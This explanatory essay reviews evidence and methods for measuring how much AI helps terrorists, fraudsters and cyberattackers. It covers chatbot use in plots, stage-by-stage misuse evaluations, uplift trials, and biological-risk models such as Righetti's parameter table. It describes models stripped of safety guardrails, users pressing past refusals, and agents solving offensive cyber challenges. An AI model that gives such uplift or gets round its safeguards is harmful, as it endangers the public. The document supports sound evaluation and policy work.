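The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Its analysis, *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), describes a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the suspected planning, but have released few details. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT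 in planning the explosion.

Kempkey and colleagues reviewed the 2025 cases and found limited evidence that AI had improved the outcome of any attack beyond what older methods would have achieved. They also quote David Wells, who judged in September 2025 that terrorists' adoption of generative AI "has remained largely ad hoc and experimental". Wells added that no public case appeared to involve a capability that would have been hard to get by other means, which is very nearly a finding of no uplift over those means.

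A later field study in Nigeria casts some doubt on that assessment. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years ago. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Interviewees said both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions. Most of these uses are operational, and they sound much more systematic than "ad hoc".

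The interviews still depend on what former members remember and choose to tell, and they concern conventional fighting. Someone who says a chatbot made an attack go better can't know how it would have gone without one. But the study exposes a weakness in Wells's evidence. Wells could assess only public cases, and much of Boko Haram's use of chatbots became public because a researcher asked about it.

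### Why use is not uplift

Plotters use everyday tools such as maps and phones, so more of them will consult chatbots as AI use becomes more common, even if the chatbots are useless to them.

Measuring uplift requires comparing plotters who used AI with those who didn't, and arrest records make that comparison misleading because they omit the plotters who got away. Suppose that 50 of 100 plotters use AI, and that it helps them avoid detection. Police catch 40 of the 50 who don't use it but only 20 of the 50 who do. A researcher with the arrest files sees 20 AI users, all of whom failed, and might conclude that AI doesn't help. In fact, AI tripled the number who got away, from 10 of 50 to 30 of 50.

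Case files could also overstate the share of plotters who use AI, if chat records help police identify suspects. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether this bias is stronger than the opposite one.

Tests of the models don't settle this either. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that four leading chatbots all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Without a comparison group, this is not evidence of uplift.

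Kempkey and colleagues treat expected harm as the product of how often people attempt catastrophic attacks, how often they succeed, and how much harm a success does. For the near term, they consider it a "realistic possibility" that AI help with planning will raise the first two, and unlikely that it will raise the third. They use a British intelligence scale, on which a realistic possibility is a chance of somewhat under 50%. As AI agents improve, they expect increases in attempts and successes to become "likely or probable", which means 55% to 75%. These ratings cover the chance of any increase, regardless of its size, so an 80% chance of a tiny increase would rank above a 50% chance of an enormous one.

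The split between attempts and successes is useful because the available cases are very poor evidence about attempts. AI might persuade more people that an attack is within their reach without improving anyone's plan, and an evaluation that grades plans would miss this effect.

Kempkey and colleagues point out that weapons manuals have circulated freely for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which is a good reason to doubt that information alone does much. However, they argue that a manual can't answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can, but every conversation with another person could expose the plot. An AI system offers some of the mentor's help without that risk. This seems to be the best argument that AI planning help differs in kind from what came before, and it concerns secrecy at least as much as knowledge.

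### What investigators can see beforehand

How much this secrecy helps attackers depends on how plots are discovered. In *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (2006), Brent Smith and colleagues used American court records to reconstruct what terrorists had done before their attacks. Preparation included meetings, purchases and often lesser crimes. Nearly half of the offenders lived within 30 miles of their target, so local police had some chance of noticing the preparations.

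Most of this conduct would appear in a crime script but not in a laboratory test. AI can replace some conversations, but an attacker who gets all their advice from a chatbot still has to buy things and travel, which other people can notice.

However, Smith and colleagues worked backwards from people whom prosecutors had already charged. In hindsight a purchase looks like preparation, but at the time it resembled thousands of others made by people with no bad intentions. The study establishes that the people charged left visible signs, but not how often an investigator would have recognised those signs in time, or how visible the people who never reached court were.

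### Predictions and earlier false alarms

Because there is so little evidence, some researchers have turned to forecasting. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that its authors call falsifiable. Juelich is a co-author, so the paper and the Boko Haram study are not fully independent warnings.

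Stephen Casper, another author, explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in an interview titled *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* Casper and his coauthors count a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds a billion dollars. He expects a very large AI-enabled incident to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

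Having these predictions in writing before an attack is good, but the one about models is hard to prove wrong. Only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would refute it, and after an attack few people would describe the model's safeguards as good. The prediction would need a definition of "poorly safeguarded" set in advance. The predictions are also about how the first attack will happen, so ten years without an attack would not count against them.

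Forecasts in this field have a poor record. After the attacks of September 2001, senior American officials became preoccupied with terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The fear that Iraq might supply them helped lead to the 2003 invasion, but Iraq had no such weapons. Over the next two decades terrorists used only fairly crude chemical weapons, even when Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and a large population to tax. The officials had paid a lot of attention to what al-Qaeda's leaders wanted and claimed to have, but too little to whether they could acquire such weapons.

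That history is a good reason to start with a low estimate but a weaker reason to keep one, because it comes from a period when the barriers were high, and the dispute now is whether AI lowers them. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The current warnings are also based on measurements of what models can do, which are better evidence than an enemy's boasts, though they have the gaps described in earlier sections.

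Terrorists mostly stick to methods they know will work. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol's figures for 2024, which list 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. So the first AI-assisted attack to injure more than 50 people may well be a conventional one, which the nine Belfer predictions would not cover because they are limited to cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. This is reasonable given the actual cases, since the plots in which people are already using AI are conventional. Conventional plots are also common enough that researchers might one day compare those that used AI with those that didn't, which they are unlikely to manage for biological plots.

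## How can uplift be measured stage by stage?

Few biological attacks are on record, so researchers have to run experiments to learn where AI helps. Fraud and computer crime are easier to study because they are common and much of the work happens on a screen. Researchers have built tests that follow each of these crimes from start to finish.

### Six stages of fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* describes how Kimberly Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the help that language models give with romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. They divided each crime into six stages: planning and preparation, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement and execution, evasion, and scaling. They wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage, then asked the model all twelve in order in a single conversation.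 Police and policy specialists checked the stages, the questions and the marking scheme.

Each crime came in three versions: one for a lone offender without technical skills, one for a lone offender with them, and one for an organised group. Testing fourteen models in various settings produced 1,674 conversations of twelve questions each, or 20,088 evaluations. The team ran each evaluation five times.

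Each answer got two scores from 1 to 6. "Actionability" measures whether the answer is ready to use, and "information access" measures whether the model gathers information better than a web search would. On both scales, 1 is a refusal and 2 is generic or easily found material. An answer that someone could use immediately gets 4 for actionability, and detailed guidance that is normally hard to find gets 4 for information access. The top levels are for outputs such as tools that carry out the task almost unaided.

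Most answers were of little use. For actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2 and 7.5% scored 4 or more. Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safety guardrails, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability. The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the team varied, but the framing of the requests also affected the results.

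UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, slightly oversimplifies when it concludes that safety training determines the risk and capability does not. An ordinary model from the French company Mistral, not an uncensored one, had the highest predicted score for information access. Among models that reason before they answer, longer reasoning was associated with more help.

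Mai and colleagues did not publish results by stage, though they have the data. Two of every twelve questions concern evasion, which makes 3,348 evaluations for that stage alone. Their statistical analysis includes the model, the type of fraud and the type of offender, but not the stage. So the most detailed public test of a crime's stages doesn't show whether models help more with evasion than with planning.

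Even a full breakdown by stage would be hard to interpret, because the evasion stage always came fifth. A low evasion score could reflect either limited knowledge of evasion or more cautious answers after eight earlier questions.

The large number of evaluations also makes the results look more precise than they are. Mai and colleagues give a range of 88.3% to 88.7% for their main actionability figure, but all the evaluations use the same 216 questions, 36 for each stage. The narrow range therefore mostly reflects how these models answer these questions. Another 216 questions about the same crimes might have produced a noticeably different figure.

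### Attack chains in computer security

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) decided what to test by finding where attackers struggle. They started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. They divided these into the stages of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, then used records of past break-ins and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. Then they selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

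An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind the models of late 2026, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its solve rate was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities.

The DeepMind team concluded that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). The complaint about biosecurity tests is very similar, but here a measurement supports it, because the model did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities and best at one of the skills that evaluators tend to neglect.

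The sample is small, though. The published percentages fit 6 challenges solved out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, or 11 out of 50 in total. The operational security challenges may also have been easier. The team suggests that the model did better on them because they depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues want to measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for each stage, compared with what a person using other tools would need. This would account for differences in difficulty, because a stage that is easy for everyone leaves little to save. They describe how to calculate the saving, but they mainly report solve rates, which don't measure uplift.

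Biosecurity researchers would find this method hard to copy. They don't have thousands of biological incidents from which to identify the common routes and the stages that demand a lot of resources. Evasion is also much easier to test on a computer network, where detection software either raises an alarm or doesn't.

### Who takes part, and with what tools?

Neither study had human participants. Mai and colleagues varied the offender described in the questions, but this made very little difference to the answers. This is a good reason not to treat a described novice as a substitute for a real one. Real novices ask vague questions, misunderstand the reply and give up.

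Trials with people have their own problems. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them about biology. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are quite different. Participants also vary in how well they use AI. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

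A trial measures what people can do with a model at their current skill level. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know what people will be able to do with it in two years. The interviewees suggested measuring participants' skill with AI at recruitment, giving everyone some training, and spreading experienced users across the groups.

A comparison group without AI is becoming harder to set up. Search engines now include AI answers, so, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, people with "only the internet" may be getting AI help anyway. They can also go home and ask a chatbot, a problem drug trials usually don't have. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study,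 when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

The fraud study had no comparison group. Instead, experts judged what a web search would probably have found. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but still describe their results as showing "relatively minimal uplift". The results show that the models gave little help, which is slightly different from showing little uplift. If the experts overestimated what an ordinary person can find with a search engine, some of that help deserved a higher score.

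A single baseline may also be much stronger at some stages than at others. Most adults can already plan a train journey, so even a perfect itinerary from a chatbot gives them little uplift. Good advice on a failed experiment could give them much more, because few can diagnose the failure themselves.

### What counts as success, and who decides?

Researchers can check most laboratory results with instruments, but concealment works only if other people fail to notice something. To measure concealment, researchers have to either simulate those people or ask experts to guess what they would do.

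Grading by experts is slow, so Mai and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers, and checked a sample against human experts. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. For actionability, the AI's agreement with the experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. For information access, the AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.79 and 0.76). The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85 for the 0.72 figure.

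Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader for written laboratory instructions, described in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. It did as well as human experts in preliminary checks, but they say it needs a more rigorous study.

Automatic grading makes it practical to score every stage many times, but a grader whose scores match those of experts will also reproduce their mistakes. This matters more for operational plans than for laboratory instructions, because someone could in principle try out the instructions to check the experts' judgment, but nobody will carry out the plans.

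Experts who estimate the chance that an attack plan would work also have trouble calibrating their estimates. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters can correct a habit of guessing too high or too low because they find out the next day whether it rained. Experts who grade attack plans can't do this because they never find out whether the plans would work.

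A comparison between two groups can be accurate despite some of these errors, depending on how the researchers express the result. Suppose the true chance of success is 2% for plans written without AI and 4% for plans written with it, and the experts overestimate each chance by ten percentage points. They will report 12% and 14%. The difference is still two points, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2, which makes a doubling of the chance of success look like a small increase.

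One remedy that came up in the interviews is to ask experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, what they think each possible result would imply about the real world. They may still be wrong, but this stops them from deciding afterwards that the result means whatever they already believed.

### Refusals in the score

A refusal gets the lowest mark on both of the fraud study's scales, below a useless answer. This scoring makes sense for judging how much help the public can get, but it can hide what the model is able to do, as question benchmarks can.

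Refusals can also distort a comparison of stages. If a company's filters are strict about laboratory questions and relaxed about travel and logistics, the model will seem to help mainly with operations, even if it knows more about biology. The reverse can also happen. Unless refusals and the quality of the answers given are reported separately, nobody can tell whether a stage-by-stage result reflects the model's abilities or its filters.

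Participants could also get quite different amounts of help from the same model depending on how persistent they are after a refusal. In a computer security trial by RAND, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

### Separate stages or one sequence

A trial in sequence is more realistic, but people who fail early never reach the later stages. The ten-person laboratory trial at Los Alamos is a good illustration. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. These are the results of the first attempt:

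| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 5 |
| Day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

Most of the failures came on the second day, which we could not have seen from a single score for the whole task. Everyone who reached the third day succeeded, but only one person in the internet group reached it, so we can learn almost nothing from that day's results.

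Larger trials have the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 20 are skilled. Without AI, only the 20 skilled people pass stage one. With AI, 40 of the unskilled people pass as well. At stage two, 80% of skilled people and 30% of unskilled people succeed, with or without AI. The success rate at stage two is then 80% in the group without AI (16 of 20) and 47% in the group with it (28 of 60). AI appears to lower the success rate at stage two, but the rate is lower only because AI helped more unskilled people reach that stage.

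Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos trial, recommend what they call segmentation, in which participants attempt each part of the task even if they failed the part before. Researchers can then see where each person goes wrong and get a full set of results for every part. Amazon's graders did something similar on paper, judging each stage as if the earlier ones had gone well.

Testing the stages separately leaves out the work of joining them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose and begin to use specialised biology tools, and found that they could. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the leading models picked the right tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to link their choices together, which a test of single choices would have missed. Multiplying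 the success rates of separate stages doesn't fully solve this problem, because a decision that looks fine at one stage can cause problems at another.

Testing stages in sequence can also reveal effects that carry over from one stage to the next. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a security trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. They gave 157 people three complete attack chains to work through, and about half of the people had AI. On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it. For people with technical training, the difference was 5 points. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

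The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. If so, a chatbot may help novices mainly by keeping them from giving up, which a test of isolated stages would probably not detect. But very few people finished the harder chains, so there was less chance to observe uplift near the end.

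Segmentation is better for finding out where a model helps, while a full sequence is better for finding out whether that help lets anyone complete every stage. A developer who can run only one of them has to decide which finding matters more.

### The price of many comparisons

Measuring every stage increases the risk of chance results, as OpenAI found with its 50 tests. A trial that measures two things at each of ten stages makes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the model has no effect, a 5% significance threshold for each gives about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each comparison to 0.25%.

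The stricter test needs more people. Suppose 20% of participants can complete a stage unaided, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. They need about 80 people in each group for a single test at the 5% significance level, and about 150 at the 0.25% level. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to be a safety concern, which would raise the 150 to about 220.

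Few trials are that big. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, the success rate would have to rise from 20% to about 44% to be detected with one test, or to about 53% with 20 tests. A typical trial that measured every stage could easily miss a doubling of the success rate at any of them.

In practice the problem is somewhat less severe, because the comparisons are rarely independent. Careful people tend to do well at every stage, so the chance of a false alarm is usually below 64%, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be.

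Vaccaro and colleagues share OpenAI's concern about missing a real danger, and argue that safety researchers should correct leniently in any case. They want researchers to publish results with and without the correction, along with each effect's size and margin of error. This seems better than relying only on a strict pass mark, like the one in Amazon's rule for material uplift. Readers can treat an uncorrected result as a reason to re-examine a stage and a corrected one as a finding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that developers should state how large an effect their study could detect.

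Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and say that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer a detailed record of how participants use the model and where they go wrong. Their own observations were useful. For example, they noticed that an earlier version of the chatbot confidently described controls that the equipment did not have.

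But they go too far when they say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes or no from these studies. A developer with a capability threshold eventually has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and even a detailed description of ten people cannot show whether a difference is real or due to chance.

### Models that change before the trial is over

The main result of RAND's security trial was already out of date when RAND published it on 28 May 2026. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved all of them, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total and with very little human guidance.

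The trial was reasonable, but it measured what people could do with a chatbot, and a few months later they no longer needed to do most of the work themselves. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a condition in which the AI works alone. That condition may soon matter most for tasks on a computer. Much of a biological attack still requires a person to do physical work, so human participants remain important in trials of those stages.

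Sperisen and colleagues also conclude that security tests now need active defenders who can notice an attack and respond. A passive target can't show whether an attacker would avoid detection. Tests with defenders cost more, and the result depends on how good the defenders are, but they let evaluators observe whether an attacker evades detection, whereas evaluators in the published planning studies in biology could only guess.

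Models can also change during a trial. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study. If this happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants are using different products under the same name. The obvious remedy is to guarantee researchers access to a fixed version, which requires the developers' cooperation.

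Several proposals aim to make trials faster or to get more out of old ones. Researchers could use AI agents as pilot participants to find badly designed tasks before paying any humans. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how much uplift to expect from a rise in each score, then use those estimates to forecast a new model's uplift. They would run another trial only if the forecast was worrying.

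The forecasting idea is attractive for the laboratory stages, which have plenty of benchmarks, although very few trials are available so far to estimate the formula. It helps much less with the operational stages, which have few benchmarks or trials.

Testing agents instead of people also requires evaluators to make new choices, such as how many attempts to allow. An agent that gets ten attempts at a task will usually look more capable than the same agent with one. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that evaluators often leave such choices unstated, even though they change what the results imply about risk. They give advice on how to define, design, run, score and document these tests.

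### What safe proxies leave unknown

Randomising participants can't establish how well a safe proxy task represents a real attack. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the medical example of a trial that might prove AI summaries save doctors time without establishing that they preserve the clinical meaning. Similarly, a high score on a planning task doesn't establish that the plan would work.

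Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an example of a minimum standard for checking a proxy against similar harmless tasks. Under this standard, proxy scores should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks (an R² above 0.25, or a correlation above about 0.5). A proxy could therefore pass while leaving nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

A good proxy can measure whether people find the right information, notice the model's errors, learn a skill and keep going when something fails. These are important parts of uplift, and evaluators can score them in both operational and laboratory tasks.

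Proxies are much worse at capturing the attacker's situation. Participants know that nobody will arrest them, haven't spent months keeping a secret from their family, and can leave when the session ends. Some people who write an excellent plan would lose their nerve, and no published uplift trial measures whether a model makes that more or less likely.

Any proxy also covers only some of the possible routes. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. This is a particular problem in the operational stages, where an attacker who meets an obstacle can often do something else. A laboratory procedure can succeed in only a limited number of ways, so a test of a few of them may be fairly representative. But nobody knows how many ways there are to avoid attention, so a trial of three would provide little evidence about the rest.

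## How do gains at separate stages add up to risk?

Trials and benchmarks measure how much a model helps with one task or a few. To judge the danger, a developer or government also needs to know how that help changes the number of successful attacks. The usual method is to multiply:

Expected successes a year = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the number of attempts a year. Each p is the chance of completing one stage for an attacker who has already completed all the earlier ones. The formula is exact under that condition, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the right values for N and each p are hard to find.

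### A chain of four stages

If four hypothetical stages, A to D, have success chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of completing all four is their product, 0.01. Ten attempts a year would then produce one success a decade on average.

| Change | A | B | C | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| Ten points more at A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.012 |
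| Ten points more at B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| A fifth more at every stage | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.021 |
| B becomes much easier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.060 |

Raising B by ten points, from 10 to 20, doubles the product, while raising A by ten points, from 50 to 60, increases it by only a fifth. The effect of a gain depends on its size relative to the starting value, so B, which starts lower, is the bottleneck.

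It makes sense to test the bottleneck first, because help there can raise the overall chance of success the most. Making stage A certain to succeed would only double that chance, whereas making stage B certain would multiply it by ten. If B were nearly impossible, help with the other stages would hardly matter.

It is a much weaker reason to test only the bottleneck, because perfect help with A, C and D together would also multiply the product by ten. A model that improved every stage by just a fifth would slightly more than double the product. A trial of B alone would probably miss this, because it would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

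The bottleneck can also change. Once B has risen to 0.6, D is the hardest stage. Raising D by ten points would then add 15 successes per thousand attempts, six times the 2.5 it would have added before B became easier. A developer who had tested only B would not know how much its model helps with D.

Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that, in biology, help with stages that mainly require information may add little while the physical stages remain hard, but that automation is making the physical stages easier. They therefore treat the bottleneck as temporary reassurance and say it has to be rechecked, but none of the indicators they propose directly measures delivery. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also reports that many of the experts interviewed rejected the idea that any single barrier blocks every attempt, or that removing one would guarantee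 success.

### What a simple product leaves out

People often multiply the average success rates at each stage, which underestimates overall success when some attackers are better at every stage. Suppose half of attackers have an 80% chance at each of two stages and the other half have a 20% chance. Then 34% of attackers complete both stages, whereas multiplying the 50% averages gives only 25%. The averages miss that most of the attackers who reach the second stage are the more able ones.

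When AI helps less able people pass one stage, the average success rate at the next stage can fall, as it can in a trial that tests stages in sequence. If these people raise the success rate at stage B from 0.1 to 0.2 but have only a 0.25 chance of passing stage C, the average at C falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the product of the success rates rises by half instead of doubling.

Attackers may also be able to try again after a failure. Ten independent tries at B, each with a 10% chance, would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real tries are less independent, because someone who has misunderstood a problem tends to repeat the mistake. Repeated tries also take time that many people won't spend. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32% would spend three months and 8% a year. Most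 of the science graduates who could succeed without AI would come from that persistent minority. A model would therefore have to help a great deal within three to six months to raise the graduates' overall success rate much, unless it also led more people to keep going.

Some stages can be completed by more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success and the attacker can try both, the chance of completing the stage is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Anterola and colleagues warn that counting only one route underestimates the risk. A model could raise the chance of success just by pointing out the second route, without making either one easier.

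Finally, people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, so a more capable model may also increase N. Righetti calculates that, for science graduates, raising only the laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the rate of attempts to one in a million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

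### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, built the model to work out what the result of an uplift trial would mean for the risk of an attack. It covers one scenario, in which a person or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. States, larger groups and other kinds of weapon would need separate models.

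The model multiplies five parameters to get the yearly probability of such an epidemic, then multiplies that probability by a sixth to get expected deaths. Righetti estimates the parameters for three groups of people, first without the new AI help and then with it. The arrows in the table show what changes.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
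| A: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would then succeed operationally | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

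The changes represent a future AI system that crosses two thresholds. It would count as an "AI Lab Coach" if, in a randomised trial, it enabled ten percentage points more science graduates to complete a demanding virology procedure within three months. The comparison group would have the internet and AI models from 2023. Active Site's trial, the closest to this design so far, found no clear gain in its core tasks with models from mid-2025.

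Righetti's proposed trial has 100 participants, which is probably too few. With 50 in each group and true success rates of 1% and 11%, a standard exact test would detect the difference only about a third of the time, so a system with the specified effect could easily appear to fall short of it.

The system would count as an "AI Ops Coach" if it enabled science graduates to write, within two weeks, attack plans that averaged 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Unlike the laboratory threshold, this one depends on experts' opinions of written plans.

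### From 0.15% to 1.0% a year

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. The brackets in the next table contain 90% credible intervals, the ranges that the forecasters thought 90% likely to include the true value. All figures assume nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Without the new AI help | With both coaches |
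|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti's central estimates amount to one epidemic in about 670 years without the new help and one a century with it. The large overlap between the intervals does not mean that the increase could easily be zero, because much of the uncertainty concerns parameters that are the same in both estimates, such as the chance that a release causes an epidemic. If Righetti has that chance wrong by a factor of two, both probabilities are wrong by the same factor and the rise is still about sevenfold.

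The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The probability rises less steeply because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

Multiplying the central values by hand gives 0.16% and 1.1%, which are close enough to the results of Righetti's simulations to show where the increase comes from. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without the new help, while science graduates account for about 60% with it. If the model made nobody more willing to try, the final figure would be about 0.7%. A substantial part of the estimated increase therefore comes from an assumption about people's motives, which capability tests don't measure.

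Righetti also considers a third threshold, for AI that helps discover more dangerous viruses. Adding it raises the probability to 1.3% and expected deaths to about 52,000 a year.

### Why the operational figure does not change

In the summary table, Righetti describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". This label is wrong, because Righetti defines O in the section on parameters as the share who succeed at the operational stages after succeeding in the laboratory. O also stays the same in both scenarios, which looks like a mistake because the system in the second one is good at operational planning and more people attempt an attack. The value of O for science graduates is inconsistent across the paper, at 33% in the executive summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in the text.

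O stays the same because Righetti assumes, in a footnote, that two effects roughly cancel out. AI makes everyone better at operations, but it also gets less capable people through the laboratory stages. Without help, these people would be worse at operations than those who could have completed the laboratory stages alone.

The assumption is reasonable, but it hides how much the operational help contributes. If the newcomers would have pulled O down from 26% to 13% without the Ops Coach, then the Ops Coach would double the number of graduates able to carry out an attack, even though O appears unchanged. If the newcomers were just as capable as everyone else, an unchanged O would mean that the Ops Coach had no effect. Righetti separated the two success rates partly so that the model could represent AI affecting them differently, but the published results don't separate the Lab Coach's effect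 from the Ops Coach's.

The evidence for O is also thin. Righetti looked for comparable activities and found success rates ranging from 6% for plots against American presidents (2 of 32 at least injured the target) to 78% for a set of elaborate heists (18 of 23). Many interviewees thought the operational stages were considerably easier than the laboratory ones, which supports testing the laboratory stages first, but they also stressed that lone attackers are often incompetent. Five of the eleven reviewers doubted that O was a useful parameter, and one found it "too intertwined" with laboratory success to estimate separately.

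### A general method

Righetti starts with a hypothetical trial result. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, published a method that starts with benchmark scores. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the same three factors as Kempkey and colleagues: attempts, chance of success and harm. Their method has six steps:

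1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The method is more flexible than a single chain because it allows for stages with several routes, routes that exclude one another, and causes that affect several stages, such as an attacker's skill. But it does not link the number of attempts to the chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that better odds would probably attract more attackers, an effect Righetti includes by raising R.

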